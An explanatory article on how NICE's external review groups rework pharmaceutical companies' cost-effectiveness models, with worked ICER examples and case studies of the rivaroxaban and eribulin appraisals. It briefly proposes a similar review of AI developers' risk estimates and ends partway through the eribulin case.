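# How NICE's evidence review groups test companies' cost-effectiveness models, and what a similar review of AI risk estimates would need

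## What NICE decides, and who supplies the numbers

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) is the public body that decides which medicines and other treatments the National Health Service (NHS) in England should fund. It considers how well a treatment works and whether the benefit justifies the price. Usually the company that sells the treatment, rather than NICE, models these benefits and costs. An independent group of researchers then checks and reworks the model, and a committee considers both the company's model and the group's work before making a recommendation. Developers of the most capable AI systems also write their own accounts of the risks their systems pose, and a similar procedure could help check those accounts.

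The UK government set NICE the task of advising the NHS on new and existing treatments in 1999. Charlton (2019), in *NICE and Fair?*, traced how NICE's policies changed over the following two decades and found that the core of its method stayed the same. A technical stage first estimates a treatment's value for money, and in a later judgement stage a committee weighs that estimate against other considerations.

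When NICE recommends a treatment through this programme, which it calls technology appraisal, regulations from 2013 require the health service to fund it, normally within three months, according to NICE's current manual (NICE, 2022). Most other NICE advice, such as its clinical guidelines, creates no such duty. NICE says it recommends 91% of medicines, or around 70 a year. Companies can agree a confidential discount with the NHS during the process, so this high rate does not show that committees usually accept a company's first offer.

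### QALYs and ICERs

To compare a cancer drug with an arthritis drug, NICE needs a common unit of benefit. It uses the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health or its equivalent. Analysts multiply the time a patient spends in a state of health by a weight for quality of life in that state, where 1 is full health and 0 is a state as bad as death. Ten years at a weight of 0.5 equals 5 QALYs. The weights usually come from questionnaires, and Charlton notes that NICE now expects companies to use one called the EQ-5D unless they can give empirical evidence against it.

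The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, or ICER, then relates the extra benefit to the extra cost. Analysts always calculate it against a comparator, the existing treatment that the new one would replace:

ICER = (cost of new treatment − cost of comparator) ÷ (QALYs with new treatment − QALYs with comparator)

In an invented example, patients on the existing treatment live for six years with a quality-of-life weight of 0.5. A new medicine raises the weight to 0.6, and the company believes it also adds a year of life.

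| | Years of life | Quality weight | QALYs | Cost per patient | ICER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing treatment | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 | £10,000 | – |
| New medicine, one extra year of life | 7 | 0.6 | 4.2 | £46,000 | £30,000 |
| New medicine, half an extra year | 6.5 | 0.6 | 3.9 | £46,000 | £40,000 |

In the middle row, the medicine costs £36,000 more and yields 1.2 more QALYs, so each extra QALY costs £30,000. The last row changes only the length of the survival gain, and the ICER rises by a third. Real models are much more complicated. They discount future costs and benefits, and they often have to project survival well past the end of the clinical trial, so that much of the result can depend on years that nobody has yet observed.

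In 2004 NICE introduced its reference case, a set of published rules for submitted analyses, to stop analysts from calculating the ratio in whatever way suits them. A company may depart from the rules but has to justify the departure and keep the result separate. Some of the rules involve value judgements as well as technical choices. Charlton points out that in 1999 an analysis could count a treatment's effect on economic productivity, but later editions of the manual excluded it, so the ICER leaves out any productivity benefit from getting people back to work.

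### The threshold

An ICER means little without a threshold for how much to pay for a QALY. The NHS has a limited budget, so money spent on one treatment is not available for other patients. Charlton explains that, in theory, the threshold is the point above which other patients lose more health than the new treatment provides.

From 2004 NICE published this threshold as a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. The range is now £25,000 to £35,000. NICE announced the rise in December 2025, to start in April 2026, and has since said in a Q&A that the new range is in place. *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs*, a conference abstract by consultants, gives the exact dates as 1 December and 1 April.

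The government decided on the increase. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's consultation page *Changes to NICE regulations* (2025), amended regulations due to come into force on 24 March 2026 give ministers a limited power to set the standard threshold by direction. The new range applies to new appraisals and to those already under way in April. NICE will not revisit treatments it refused under the old range, though a company can ask for a new appraisal if it has good reason, such as significant new evidence. NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year as a result of the increase. Older appraisals used the previous range of £20,000 to £30,000.

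Neither end of the range is an automatic cut-off. Under the 2004 rules, a committee had to give specific reasons for accepting an ICER above £20,000, and increasingly strong ones above £30,000. One of those reasons was the degree of certainty about the ICER, and from 2008 NICE told committees in its methods guide to be more cautious when they were less sure of the figure. Two medicines with the same ICER could therefore get different decisions. A reviewer can also affect a decision by showing that the company's figure is uncertain, even without producing a better one.

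Some treatments have had higher limits. In 2009 NICE began to give extra weight to medicines that extend the lives of terminally ill patients, which in effect raised the threshold for these medicines to £50,000. A separate programme for ultra-rare diseases uses a range of £100,000 to £300,000, which the April 2026 change did not affect.

### From scope to guidance

In a NICE appraisal, the company supplies the evidence and, in the usual process, the model. The review group, an independent academic team, examines both and writes a report. Its official title was "evidence review group" and is now "external assessment group". A standing committee then makes the recommendation. Its members come from the NHS, universities, life sciences companies and regulation, along with lay members who understand patients' perspectives. NICE appoints them for an initial three years. NICE's own staff run the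 process and advise the committee, but the committee's recommendation is independent.

An appraisal begins with the scope, a document that sets the question and the limits of the analysis. NICE consults on a draft and can hold a workshop about it. For a medicine, the company then submits its evidence. Under NICE's manual, the company should identify every relevant study it knows of, provide reports of unpublished ones, and submit a systematic review of the clinical and cost evidence with an economic evaluation.

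The submission goes to the review group, which may correct errors in the model and re-run it under different assumptions. A small technical team of NICE staff and the committee's chair or vice chair reads the submission and the group's report and picks out the issues that need discussion. Clinical experts, patient experts and people who buy services for the NHS also contribute.

The committee then meets, first in public. Two people from the company, usually a health economist and someone with medical expertise, can attend to answer questions and comment on factual accuracy. The committee discusses confidential material in a private session, and the chair may ask them to stay for part of it. The company does not see all of this material. For example, if the NHS already buys the comparator at a secret discount, the review group can put its calculations for that case in a confidential appendix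 that the company under appraisal does not receive.

*Issues Related to the Frequency of Exploratory Analyses by Evidence Review Groups* (Kaltenthaler, Carroll and colleagues, 2016) describes what normally follows in the appraisals it covers. The committee's findings go into draft guidance, interested parties comment on the draft in a consultation, and the committee settles the final guidance after further consideration. Older documents call these stages the appraisal consultation document (ACD) and the final appraisal determination (FAD). Members of the public can also comment on the draft, and NICE has an appeal process for guidance that carries a duty to fund.

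### Single and multiple appraisals

The process described so far is the single technology appraisal, which NICE uses most often and for the first evaluation of a medicine. The company builds the model and the review group critiques it. In the older multiple technology appraisal, which can cover several treatments at once, an independent team reviews any evidence the companies submit and also builds its own model, so the committee has a calculation from people who aren't selling the treatments. The same researchers often do both jobs. The University of Exeter's *Public Health and Sport Sciences* pages, for example, describe a team that develops new economic analyses for appraisals of several technologies and carries out rapid reviews of the evidence behind individual new drugs.

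Since 2017, NICE has also offered a simpler route called cost comparison. The company argues that its treatment works at least about as well as one NICE already recommends, at a similar or lower cost (Edwards, Burgess and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical similarity in cost-comparison evaluations*). If that holds, nobody needs a complex model or an ICER. Review groups examine these submissions too, where the disagreement tends to be over whether the two treatments are really alike.

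### Who the review groups are

Most of the groups are university teams. Kaltenthaler and colleagues counted nine in 2016, seven of them at the universities of Aberdeen, Exeter, Liverpool, Sheffield, Southampton, Warwick and York. The other two were the BMJ Technology Assessment Group, which belongs to the medical publisher BMJ Group, and Kleijnen Systematic Reviews, a private research firm. An appraisal goes to a group with the capacity to take it on and no conflict of interest on the topic. In Kaltenthaler and colleagues' sample of 100 appraisals, York reviewed 18 and Warwick 5, partly because the groups hold contracts of different sizes.

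The list has changed a little since then. A membership list from ISSG (2021), the network of the groups' information specialists, carries a later entry for a Newcastle University team "from April 2022". The teams with a clearly documented role in recent years are:

- BMJ Technology Assessment Group
- Exeter (PenTAG)
- Liverpool (LRiG)
- Newcastle
- Sheffield (SCHARR)
- Southampton (SHTAC)
- Warwick Evidence
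- York (two research centres working jointly)

Whether Aberdeen and Kleijnen Systematic Reviews still hold contracts is less certain.

For medicines, the main commissioner is the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), which funds health research for the government. Its Evidence Synthesis Programme pays for research that NICE and other public bodies need, according to a notice on Contracts Finder, the government's procurement site. The contracts last several years. The University of Southampton's current one runs from 2022 to 2027, according to its page *Production of Technology Assessment Reviews (TARs)*. A group working under an NIHR contract therefore does not rely on income from the company whose model it criticises. NICE also has its own purchasing framework, through which it can hire teams to critique and revise existing models or build new ones.

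NICE changed the groups' name in 2022. An earlier NICE process guide, in the chapter *Involvement and participation*, called groups that worked on multiple appraisals "Assessment Groups" and those that worked on single appraisals "Evidence Review Groups". The January 2022 manual calls both "external assessment groups" (EAGs), a term NICE had already used in *External Assessment Centres*, a 2021 tender notice for services from April 2022. The new term also applies beyond medicines. York Health Economics Consortium, for example, describes itself as an EAG for NICE's HealthTech programme, which covers devices and diagnostics.

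### Why a company wants a low ICER

The most obvious reason is that a lower ICER makes a recommendation more likely, and a recommendation obliges the health service to pay. The company also sets the price, which is used to calculate the ICER. In the invented example above, a committee willing to pay £30,000 per QALY would accept an extra cost of £36,000 per patient if the medicine gains 1.2 QALYs, but only £27,000 if it gains 0.9. The assumption about six months of survival is therefore worth £9,000 to the company for each patient the NHS treats.

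In its *Rationale for implementation approach*, NICE recognised that a higher threshold can affect what a treatment costs, and that some companies with appraisals due to finish before April 2026 might want to delay them until the new range applied.

A company's model can favour its product without any bad faith. When there are two defensible ways to project survival, the company has a commercial reason to prefer the one that gives longer lives, and a model contains dozens of such choices. Each may be reasonable alone, but together they can tilt the result in the company's favour. The reference case limits this by fixing some of the choices. The company also has a reason to hold back, because if its model looks too optimistic, the review group may replace its assumptions and the committee has grounds for caution. These pressures discourage extreme optimism, but they do much less to prevent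 an assumption at the favourable end of what the evidence allows, because to challenge it someone has to find it in the model and work out how a less favourable value would change the result.

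## How a review group reworks a company's model

When a review group re-runs a company's model, it records how much each change moves the ICER. In *Trastuzumab Deruxtecan for Treating HER2-Positive Unresectable or Metastatic Breast Cancer*, Houten, Fleeman and colleagues (2023) describe one such review, which their group at the University of Liverpool carried out. The group had to judge whether the company had followed NICE's methods and had analysed and interpreted its evidence properly. It also had to point out other evidence, or other ways to read the same evidence, that could help the committee.

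### What the group receives

In a single technology appraisal, the company has 56 days from NICE's invitation to submit its evidence by filling in a template. NICE's user guide limits the main body of the submission to 150 pages. Appendices don't count toward that limit, but the review group needs them for a full critique.

The company also sends its economic model, which must be executable so that the group can read and change its formulas and run it again. NICE accepts models in Excel and in three more specialised programs (TreeAge, R and WinBUGS), and a company that prefers other software must tell NICE in advance. The company must give full access to the programming code and make sure that the model matches the written submission.

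A typical model follows an imaginary group of patients through time. Daiichi Sankyo, the company that submitted trastuzumab deruxtecan, built its model in Excel with four health states: stable disease on treatment, stable disease off treatment, worsened disease, and death. The model covered 40 years in more than 2,000 weekly steps. At each step, the spreadsheet multiplied the share of patients in each state by that state's costs and quality-of-life weight. The analysts added up the steps to get the total cost and QALYs for one treatment, then did the same for the comparator.

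### Checking the calculations

An obvious first test is to run the model and see whether it produces the ICER in the written submission. If it doesn't, the committee would be reading about a different analysis from the one the group reviewed. A match shows only that the company reported its model's result correctly. The group still has to check the formulas for mistakes and compare the inputs with the trials, price lists and surveys they came from.

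Some of the mistakes are basic. *A thematic analysis of the strengths and weaknesses of manufacturers' submissions* (Carroll, Kaltenthaler and colleagues, 2011) covers the first 30 review group reports from single technology appraisals. Three of the reports described calculation errors that needed correction, and 11 described other technical, structural or design errors. In one submission, the analysts used standard deviations for some inputs where they needed standard errors. A standard deviation measures how much patients differ from one another, while a standard error measures how uncertain the average is. In a trial of 100 patients, the standard deviation is ten times the standard error, so this mistake makes the average look far less certain than it is.

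Other mistakes are harder to spot. *The type and impact of Evidence Review Group (ERG) exploratory analyses* (Carroll, Kaltenthaler and Hill-McManus, 2017) quotes a cancer appraisal in which the company applied a percentage to the wrong set of patients. The company calculated the share of all trial patients who left the first stage of the model without going on to further treatment, but applied it only to those still alive at the end of that stage. If 10 of 100 patients fall into this category and 50 are still alive, this method gives 5 patients (10% of 50) instead of 10. Every number in such a formula can be a genuine trial result, so a reviewer who checked only the inputs would miss the error. In this case, correcting it raised the ICER by only £19.

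Poor documentation slows the work, because a reviewer who can't see where a number came from has to ask before they can tell whether it is wrong. In 11 of the 30 early reports, the groups complained that the company had not adequately described the model's inputs and assumptions, where some values came from, or how bias might affect them.

### Questions for the company and for doctors

The group's questions reach the company through NICE. The technical lead, the NICE analyst responsible for the appraisal, works with the group to decide whether the submission is complete and addresses the question in the scope. If the submission fails either test, the technical lead sends the company a clarification letter within 21 days of receiving it. The letter can ask for new analyses as well as explanations. The company then has 14 days to reply, and NICE can arrange a meeting with the company and the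 group if the letters don't resolve the questions.

Under this timetable, the group has about three weeks to work out what it needs to ask. The company can't use this stage to add other evidence unless NICE requests it or agrees beforehand. NICE does not validate the submission itself. If the evidence is still inadequate for a decision after all reasonable requests, NICE considers ending the appraisal.

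The group also consults its own clinical experts. If a model includes a hospital scan every three months, for example, the group's economists need a doctor to tell them whether NHS patients really have one that often. These experts are separate from the clinical experts NICE selects to give evidence to the committee, of whom there are usually no more than two for each appraisal.

Doctors can also say whether the patients in a trial resemble those who would get the medicine. Clinicians advised the Liverpool group that trastuzumab deruxtecan would be best placed as a third treatment, after two earlier ones had failed. Houten and colleagues report that patients in the company's main trial had already received a median of six treatments for advanced disease. More than half had taken another drug of the same broad type, one that NICE does not recommend. The trial patients' treatment history therefore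 differed from that of the patients the NHS would treat, which checking the model's formulas would not have revealed.

### Four reasons to re-run the model

Once the group knows what it disagrees with, it changes the model and runs it again. Each re-run that produces a new ICER is an exploratory analysis. These analyses follow from the issues the group raised in its critique (Kaltenthaler, Carroll and Hill-McManus, 2016, *The use of exploratory analyses*). Carroll and colleagues sorted them into four categories, which differ in how sure the group is that the company was wrong.

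In the clearest cases, the group is fixing errors, meaning things it considers unequivocally wrong. One group reported that "a minor [arithmetic] error has been detected" in the model for pemetrexed, a cancer medicine. The company had miscalculated the share of patients who would go on to receive two other drugs. Correcting this raised the ICER by £85, from £33,732 to £33,817.

The group may instead be correcting violations, which are departures from NICE's reference case, the scope or best practice that lead the group to consider the model unfit for purpose. Leaving out a relevant comparator is one example. In one appraisal the group wrote that the company "has failed to implement discounting correctly according to UK practice". Discounting gives costs and health benefits less weight the further they lie in the future, and NICE's rate is 3.5% a year for both. When the group applied the discount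 annually, the extra cost per patient rose by 3.9% and the QALY gain by only 1.6%, so the ICER rose by £370.

Many disputes are matters of judgement, in which the group wants to test an uncertainty or try another reasonable assumption rather than correct an error. The alternative can come from published research or the company's own data, or it can be hypothetical. In an appraisal of trastuzumab, the company assumed that doctors would monitor patients' hearts more often on epirubicin, another cancer drug, than on trastuzumab. This made treatment with epirubicin more expensive and so reduced the extra cost of trastuzumab. The group's clinical advisers suggested that "cardiac monitoring may not routinely be undertaken when treating patients with epirubicin". When the group assumed equal monitoring for both drugs, the ICER rose to £50,816. Judgements of this kind appeared in more reports than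 any other category.

The fourth category is the group's own base case, the set of assumptions that it prefers to the company's. It often combines several earlier changes. For pemetrexed, the group produced new results "to take account of each of the issues previously identified", and the ICER rose from £33,732 to £47,239. Nearly all of the increase came from the extra cost of using pemetrexed, which went up by 35%, while the QALY gain fell by 2%. A group may still have doubts about its own base case, since it has to work with the company's model and whatever evidence is available.

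In these examples the errors and the violation made little difference, but the group's full set of changes for pemetrexed made a large one. This may not be typical, because Carroll and colleagues chose the quotations only to illustrate the categories. They suggested a separate study of how much unequivocal errors change companies' ICERs.

Each category calls for a different response from the committee. The two sides should be able to agree on an arithmetic error once someone has found it. But if they disagree about how often doctors monitor patients' hearts, both may have a reasonable case, and the committee has to choose.

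### The assumptions that groups dispute most

Review groups often criticise the same parts of a model. Theriou, Pavlidou and Pepper (2025), of the consultancy Precision AQ, reviewed NICE appraisals of cancer drugs given before or around surgery. They found that the groups mainly criticised the choice of comparator, the assumption that some patients are cured, and projections of long-term results. Carroll and colleagues also found complaints about cost data in seven of the 30 early reports and about quality-of-life data in five.

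#### Survival beyond the trial

Often, many trial patients are still alive when the company submits its evidence, so the company must project how long they will live. In the main trial of trastuzumab deruxtecan, researchers had followed 184 patients for a median of 11.1 months, and 25 of them had died. The company used these results, supplemented by other studies, in a model that covered 40 years.

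To make the projection, analysts fit a mathematical curve to the trial data and extend it. Several curves can fit the data equally well but diverge after the trial ends. Suppose that patients die at a constant rate during a two-year trial and that half are alive at the end. If the rate never changes, the average patient lives for about 2.9 years from the start of the trial. If the rate halves as soon as the trial ends, the average is about 4.3 years, which is 50% longer, even though both projections match the trial data exactly.

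A good fit to the trial is therefore weak evidence for a projection. NICE also wants the projection to make clinical and biological sense and to agree with outside data, such as records of earlier patients followed for longer. It expects the company to show results for several curves. The group can then re-run the model with a different curve from the one the company chose. A less optimistic curve for the new medicine usually raises the ICER, though by less than the change in survival alone would produce, because patients who die sooner also cost the NHS less.

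#### How long the treatment effect lasts

A trial may show that patients on a new medicine are less likely to die in a given month than patients on the old one. The company then has to decide how long this advantage lasts in its model, especially after patients stop taking the medicine. A generous assumption would be that it lasts for the rest of their lives.

NICE asks for scenarios that vary how long a treatment's benefit lasts. The benefit might stop when treatment stops, fade gradually, or continue if there is a plausible clinical reason for it to last. The choice can change the ICER a lot because the NHS pays for the medicine while patients take it, and any QALYs they gain in later years come at little extra drug cost. If the group removes those later gains, most of the cost remains but there are fewer QALYs to divide it by.

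#### Quality-of-life weights

Analysts call these weights utilities. NICE prefers that patients describe their own health and that a sample of the UK public decide how much each state of health is worth. Different questionnaires give different weights for the same patients, so the company's choice of data can change the model's results.

In one of the cancer appraisals that Carroll and colleagues quote, the company gave a weight of 0.88 to patients in their first period without disease progression and 0.79 to patients in their second. The group saw no reason for the difference, since both sets of patients were in remission. When it used equal weights, the QALY gain fell by more than 10% and the ICER rose by about 11%. The percentages differ because the ICER is the extra cost divided by the QALY gain, and dividing by 0.9 is the same as multiplying by about 1.11.

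Health tends to decline with age, so a model that keeps the weight fixed over a long projection can eventually show elderly patients with a serious disease as healthier than other people their age. NICE requires the company to lower the weights as patients get older and to keep them no higher than the average for the general population.

#### The comparator

The ICER measures a difference, so it depends as much on the old treatment as on the new one. In an invented case, a new medicine costs £30,000 and provides 3.0 QALYs. Compared with an old drug that costs £10,000 and provides 2.0 QALYs, its ICER is £20,000 per QALY. Compared with a better drug that costs £14,000 and provides 2.6 QALYs, its ICER is £40,000 per QALY. The company has an incentive to use the first comparison, and the group has to find out which drug NHS patients would otherwise receive.

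The scope limits the company's choice of comparators to those it lists, which must be established practice in the NHS. A treatment that NICE has recommended only under managed access, which lets the NHS use a medicine temporarily while researchers collect more data, does not count as established practice. Even so, 13 of the 30 early reports criticised companies for leaving out a comparator they should have included, or for using a combination that the appraisal's terms did not allow.

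#### Treatment costs

To estimate what a medicine costs, the model needs to include its price, how long patients take it, what monitoring they need, which side effects they have and which treatments they receive afterwards. NICE wants prices close to what the NHS actually pays, after any discount available across the health service.

Assumptions about the comparator's costs can matter just as much. Daiichi Sankyo used trial data to estimate how long patients would take trastuzumab deruxtecan, but assumed that patients on the older drugs would continue treatment until their disease got worse. The Liverpool group did not know whether this assumption was reliable. If patients stop the older drugs sooner in practice, those drugs cost less than in the model, which raises the extra cost of the new medicine and therefore the ICER.

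### Why the group has to combine its changes

When a group disputes several assumptions, it can change each one separately to show which matters most. The separate results do not show what happens if the group is right about every assumption. In an invented example, a company claims that its medicine costs £24,000 more than the comparator and provides one extra QALY. The group thinks the extra cost is £28,000 and the gain is only 0.8 QALYs.

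| Assumptions | Extra cost | Extra QALYs | ICER | Increase over the company's ICER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's base case | £24,000 | 1.0 | £24,000 | – |
| Smaller QALY gain only | £24,000 | 0.8 | £30,000 | £6,000 |
| Higher cost only | £28,000 | 1.0 | £28,000 | £4,000 |
| Both changes | £28,000 | 0.8 | £35,000 | £11,000 |

The separate increases add up to £10,000, but the two changes together add £11,000, because the smaller QALY gain multiplies the whole ICER by 1.25, including the part added by the higher cost. The gap is much wider with larger changes. If the cost doubled and the QALY gain halved, each change alone would raise the ICER to £48,000, and both together would raise it to £96,000.

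A committee that saw only the first three rows might think the worst result was £30,000, the middle of NICE's current threshold range. The combined result is £35,000, the top of that range. Before April 2026 the upper limit was £30,000, so the combined result would have exceeded it by £5,000.

Groups sometimes present their changes as a running total, where each row adds one more change to those above it. The final ICER is correct, but the increase shown beside each change depends on the order. If the smaller QALY gain comes first, it adds £6,000 and the higher cost adds £5,000. If the higher cost comes first, it adds £4,000 and the smaller QALY gain adds £7,000. The order could therefore affect how much a reader thinks each assumption matters.

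Separate results are still useful because the committee may accept some of the group's changes and reject others. Five disputed assumptions, each with a company version and a group version, can produce 32 different ICERs. The report doesn't need to include all 32, but someone has to be able to run the combination the committee finds most convincing.

Changing several assumptions together can change which treatments a drug is compared with. In the trastuzumab appraisal that Carroll and colleagues quote, the group altered three assumptions at once, which made a different set of drugs the comparator and raised the ICER to £66,982.

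NICE recognises the same problem in its guidance on uncertainty. It values tests that change one input at a time for identifying the most influential inputs, but warns that they become less helpful for showing combined effects as the number of uncertain inputs grows. NICE therefore prefers a probabilistic analysis, in which analysts give each uncertain input a range of likely values and run the model many times with values drawn at random from those ranges. This captures the joint effect of imprecise inputs but does not normally settle a dispute between rival assumptions, such as two survival curves, so NICE also asks for separate scenarios.

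Switching values, the values an input would have to take to change the decision, need similar care. In the invented example, with the company's cost figure, the QALY gain would have to fall to about 0.69 before the ICER reached £35,000. With the group's cost figure, it would only have to fall to 0.8, which is the group's own estimate. If the company calculates a switching value while keeping all its other assumptions, its result can look safer than it is.

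### When the structure is wrong

The group can only change what the model already contains. A model's structure consists of its health states and the ways patients can move between them. If the company has simplified this structure in the wrong way, changing the numbers in the model won't fix it.

For example, a cancer model might have a single state for all patients whose disease has returned. Some may have a small tumour that surgeons can remove, while others have cancer throughout the body. The group can change the state's average cost and quality of life, but it cannot follow the two sets of patients separately, or estimate the effect of a medicine that mainly prevents the more serious kind of relapse, unless someone rebuilds that part of the model and finds data for it.

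In a single technology appraisal, the company normally does this. The group can recommend that NICE ask the company for further analyses. If the committee can't develop a recommendation without more work, NICE can pause the appraisal and request an updated model from either the company or the group. In a multiple technology appraisal, the independent team can choose the structure of its own model from the start.

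A group may decide not to re-run a very poor model, because more ICERs from it would add nothing to the decision. Carroll and colleagues therefore warn against judging a submission by the number of exploratory analyses, since a group may report none because the model was very good or because it was very bad.

Missing evidence is just as hard to overcome, even when the model's structure is reasonable. The main trial of trastuzumab deruxtecan had no comparison group, so the company had to compare its patients with those in other studies. It weighted its own patients so that, on average, they resembled the patients in each of the other studies. Houten and colleagues explain that the company could not adjust for two of the characteristics their group considered most important: whether the tumour had high levels of HER2, the protein the medicine targets, and whether the patient had already taken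 drugs against HER2. Only one of the comparison studies included patients who were similar in both respects, and that study had other problems.

The group still re-ran the model. The company's ICER against capecitabine, an older chemotherapy drug, was £47,230 per QALY, and the group's highest scenario gave £78,142. The group concluded that the company's results and its own were both unreliable and that the committee should not base its decision on either. The re-runs showed how sensitive the ICER was to the assumptions, but they could not supply the missing comparison between the medicines.

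### The report and the company's check

The group reports its work using a template it has agreed with NICE. The report covers both the clinical evidence and the economic model, and the group is responsible for its content. In the appraisals that Carroll and colleagues studied, the exploratory analyses usually had their own section.

For each key issue, the committee needs to know what the company assumed, why the group disagrees and how much the ICER changes as a result. Not every report has made this clear. Carroll and colleagues tried to divide matters of judgement into tests of uncertainty, the use of alternative data, and the group's own subjective view, but had to give up because many reports described the changes too vaguely. A committee member reading one of those reports would have had trouble telling whether a higher ICER came from better data or from the reviewers' opinion.

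NICE then sends the report to the company to check for factual errors, such as a table the group has misread or a figure it has copied wrongly. The company cannot veto the group's judgements, but it gets an early look at the criticisms it will have to answer.

Before the committee meets, NICE may add a stage called technical engagement if it thinks this could resolve some of the key issues. The company and other interested organisations then have 28 days to comment on the report. If the group has altered the model, NICE gives the company the group's analyses at this stage so the company can check them for mistakes. The company can submit new evidence only if NICE's technical team agrees that it is likely to affect the committee's judgement. One or two weeks before the meeting, the committee usually receives its papers, which include the group's report, the clarification questions and the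 company's replies.

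## Single appraisals followed from the company's figure to the decision

Once the committee has the company's model and the group's re-runs, it has to decide which ICER to believe, or whether that choice affects its decision. Published documents from four appraisals record this process from the company's first figure to the final guidance. One appraisal ended in approval, two in refusal and one in a temporary arrangement at a reduced price.

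### Rivaroxaban: approval without an agreed figure

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. When NICE appraised rivaroxaban in 2011 and 2012, the standard preventive treatment was warfarin, which slows blood clotting. Patients on warfarin need regular blood tests because too weak an effect leaves them at risk of a stroke and too strong an effect can make them bleed. Bayer's rivaroxaban is a once-a-day tablet that does not require these tests. Its provisional price was £2.10 a day.

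The final guidance, NICE's *Rivaroxaban for the prevention of stroke and systemic embolism*, gives the company's first estimate. Compared with warfarin, rivaroxaban cost an extra £740 per patient and gained 0.039 QALYs, or about two weeks in full health. The ICER was £18,883. Because the gain is so small, each further £100 of cost adds about £2,600 to the ICER.

Edwards, Hamilton and colleagues (2011) reviewed the submission for BMJ Technology Assessment Group, in a report with the same title. The group found that the company had counted some monitoring costs twice and had used an out-of-date source for deaths after a heart attack. It had not adjusted the risk of bleeding or the quality-of-life weights for patients' age. It also had not separated the clinic visits of patients whose warfarin was well controlled from those of other warfarin patients. Separating these monitoring costs was enough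 to raise the ICER to £27,281.

After making all the corrections it could, the group arrived at an extra cost of £1,134, a gain of 0.034 QALYs and an ICER of £33,758. The model's structure prevented two further changes, both of which the group expected to lower the ICER.

The biggest dispute was over the cost of monitoring warfarin. The company put it at £663 in the first year and £525 in each later year, all of which the NHS would save when a patient took rivaroxaban instead. In a parallel appraisal of dabigatran, another alternative to warfarin, the committee had discussed only £242 a year. According to NICE's *Premeeting briefing* (2011), using lower monitoring costs on top of the group's other changes raised the ICER from £33,758 to £62,568. If the QALY gain stayed at 0.034, the extra cost per patient must have nearly doubled, to about £2,100. Carroll and colleagues counted 21 exploratory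 analyses of the comparison with warfarin.

NICE's draft guidance, *Atrial fibrillation (stroke prevention)*, gives the committee's reasons for provisionally deciding against rivaroxaban. Clinical specialists said that monitoring probably cost less than the company assumed, but could not give a precise figure. The committee settled on £242, partly to keep the two appraisals consistent.

It also questioned how well the trial matched NHS patients and care. Trial patients had a higher risk of stroke than British patients with the condition generally do. Those on warfarin were within the target range only 55% of the time on average, which the specialists placed near the lower end of what they would expect in the UK. If the trial's doctors controlled warfarin less well than NHS doctors do, the trial would make rivaroxaban look better by comparison.

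The draft's discussion of cost-effectiveness does not support Carroll and colleagues' statement that the committee accepted an ICER of up to £62,568. The committee concluded that the existing model's estimates against warfarin were not appropriate, and it asked the company for new ones. These had to use UK patients' stroke risks, account for the poor control of warfarin in the trial, and include the £242 monitoring cost. They also had to use all of the trial's results, because the company's first analysis had included only the statistically significant differences.

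Bayer made most of these changes, but its main analysis put monitoring at £580 a year and used the £242 only in a side analysis. It also reduced the quality-of-life weight of patients on warfarin by 0.05 to reflect the burden of the treatment, which the committee had not asked it to do. It made no such reduction for rivaroxaban. The QALY gain grew more than sixfold and the ICER fell to £2,869.

The group objected that the company had given no reason to think rivaroxaban was free of this burden. Removing the warfarin reduction raised the ICER from £2,869 to £10,764. Because this change affects only the QALYs, the reduction must have accounted for nearly three-quarters of the company's new QALY gain. The group then used the £242 monitoring cost and made two smaller changes, which raised the ICER to £29,537.

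| Analysis | Yearly cost of monitoring warfarin | Extra cost | QALY gain | ICER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, first model | £663, then £525 | £740 | 0.039 | £18,883 |
| Group, corrected first model | Company's costs, adjusted | £1,134 | 0.034 | £33,758 |
| Group, with lower monitoring cost | £242 | – | – | £62,568 |
| Company, revised model | £580 | £705 | 0.246 | £2,869 |
| Company, side analysis | £242 | £2,220 | 0.246 | £9,031 |
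| Group, revised model | £242 | £1,815 | 0.061 | £29,537 |

The company's and the group's main ICERs now differed by a factor of ten, and the committee did not choose between them. It agreed with the group that the company should not have assumed a burden for warfarin and none for rivaroxaban. The company's evidence for the size of warfarin's burden came from a study of only 57 patients, but the committee accepted that warfarin might reduce quality of life to some degree.

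The committee also became less confident in its own monitoring figure of £242. It now considered this a conservative estimate, because comments on the draft suggested that some patients might visit a clinic as often as once a week. Both judgements pointed to an ICER below the review group's, so NICE placed the most plausible ICER between £2,870 and £29,500. The top of that range was under £30,000, so the committee could recommend rivaroxaban without settling the dispute.

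The group's highest ICER fell by more than half between the two rounds, although the group used the £242 monitoring cost both times. The main reason was that the QALY gain rose from 0.034 to 0.061. Much of that rise probably came from the committee's request to use all of the trial's results, because the same change had cut the ICER in the company's first model from £18,883 to £8,732. Bayer's cautious choice of trial data had therefore made its product look less cost-effective, and the committee's request to change it helped the company, although the committee's request on monitoring hurt it.

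### Eribulin: the group's assumptions decide the outcome

NICE already recommended eribulin, Eisai's breast cancer medicine, for patients with advanced disease who had received at least two courses of chemotherapy. Eisai wanted to extend the recommendation to patients who had received only one. In *Eribulin for Treating Locally Advanced or Metastatic Breast Cancer*, Fleeman, Bagust and colleagues (2019) describe how their group at Liverpool reviewed the company's submission.

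The main trial compared eribulin with capecitabine in 1,102 patients and found no statistically significant difference in survival. The company relied on a subgroup of 392 patients who had received one earlier course and whose tumours did not have high levels of the protein HER2. Median survival in this subgroup was 16.1 months with eribulin and 13.5 months with capecitabine. The disease got worse after about four months on either drug, so any benefit from eribulin seemed to arise only after patients had stopped responding to it.

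The company calculated an ICER of £36,244 using a discounted price for eribulin. The committee later agreed that eribulin met NICE's end-of-life criteria, which allowed the committee to accept ICERs of up to about £50,000. Eribulin would therefore have been good value on the company's figure. The group's ten revisions to the model together raised the ICER to £82,743. Three of the revisions had much larger effects than the rest.

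| Assumption | Company | Review group | Increase in ICER from this change alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the disease gets worse | 0.57 months longer with eribulin | No difference | £14,621 |
| Later drug treatment | Total treatment stops after eight months | No limit, with revised numbers of patients going on to further drugs | £11,109 |
| Quality of life after the disease gets worse | Weight of 0.68 | Lower weight from a published study | £10,904 |

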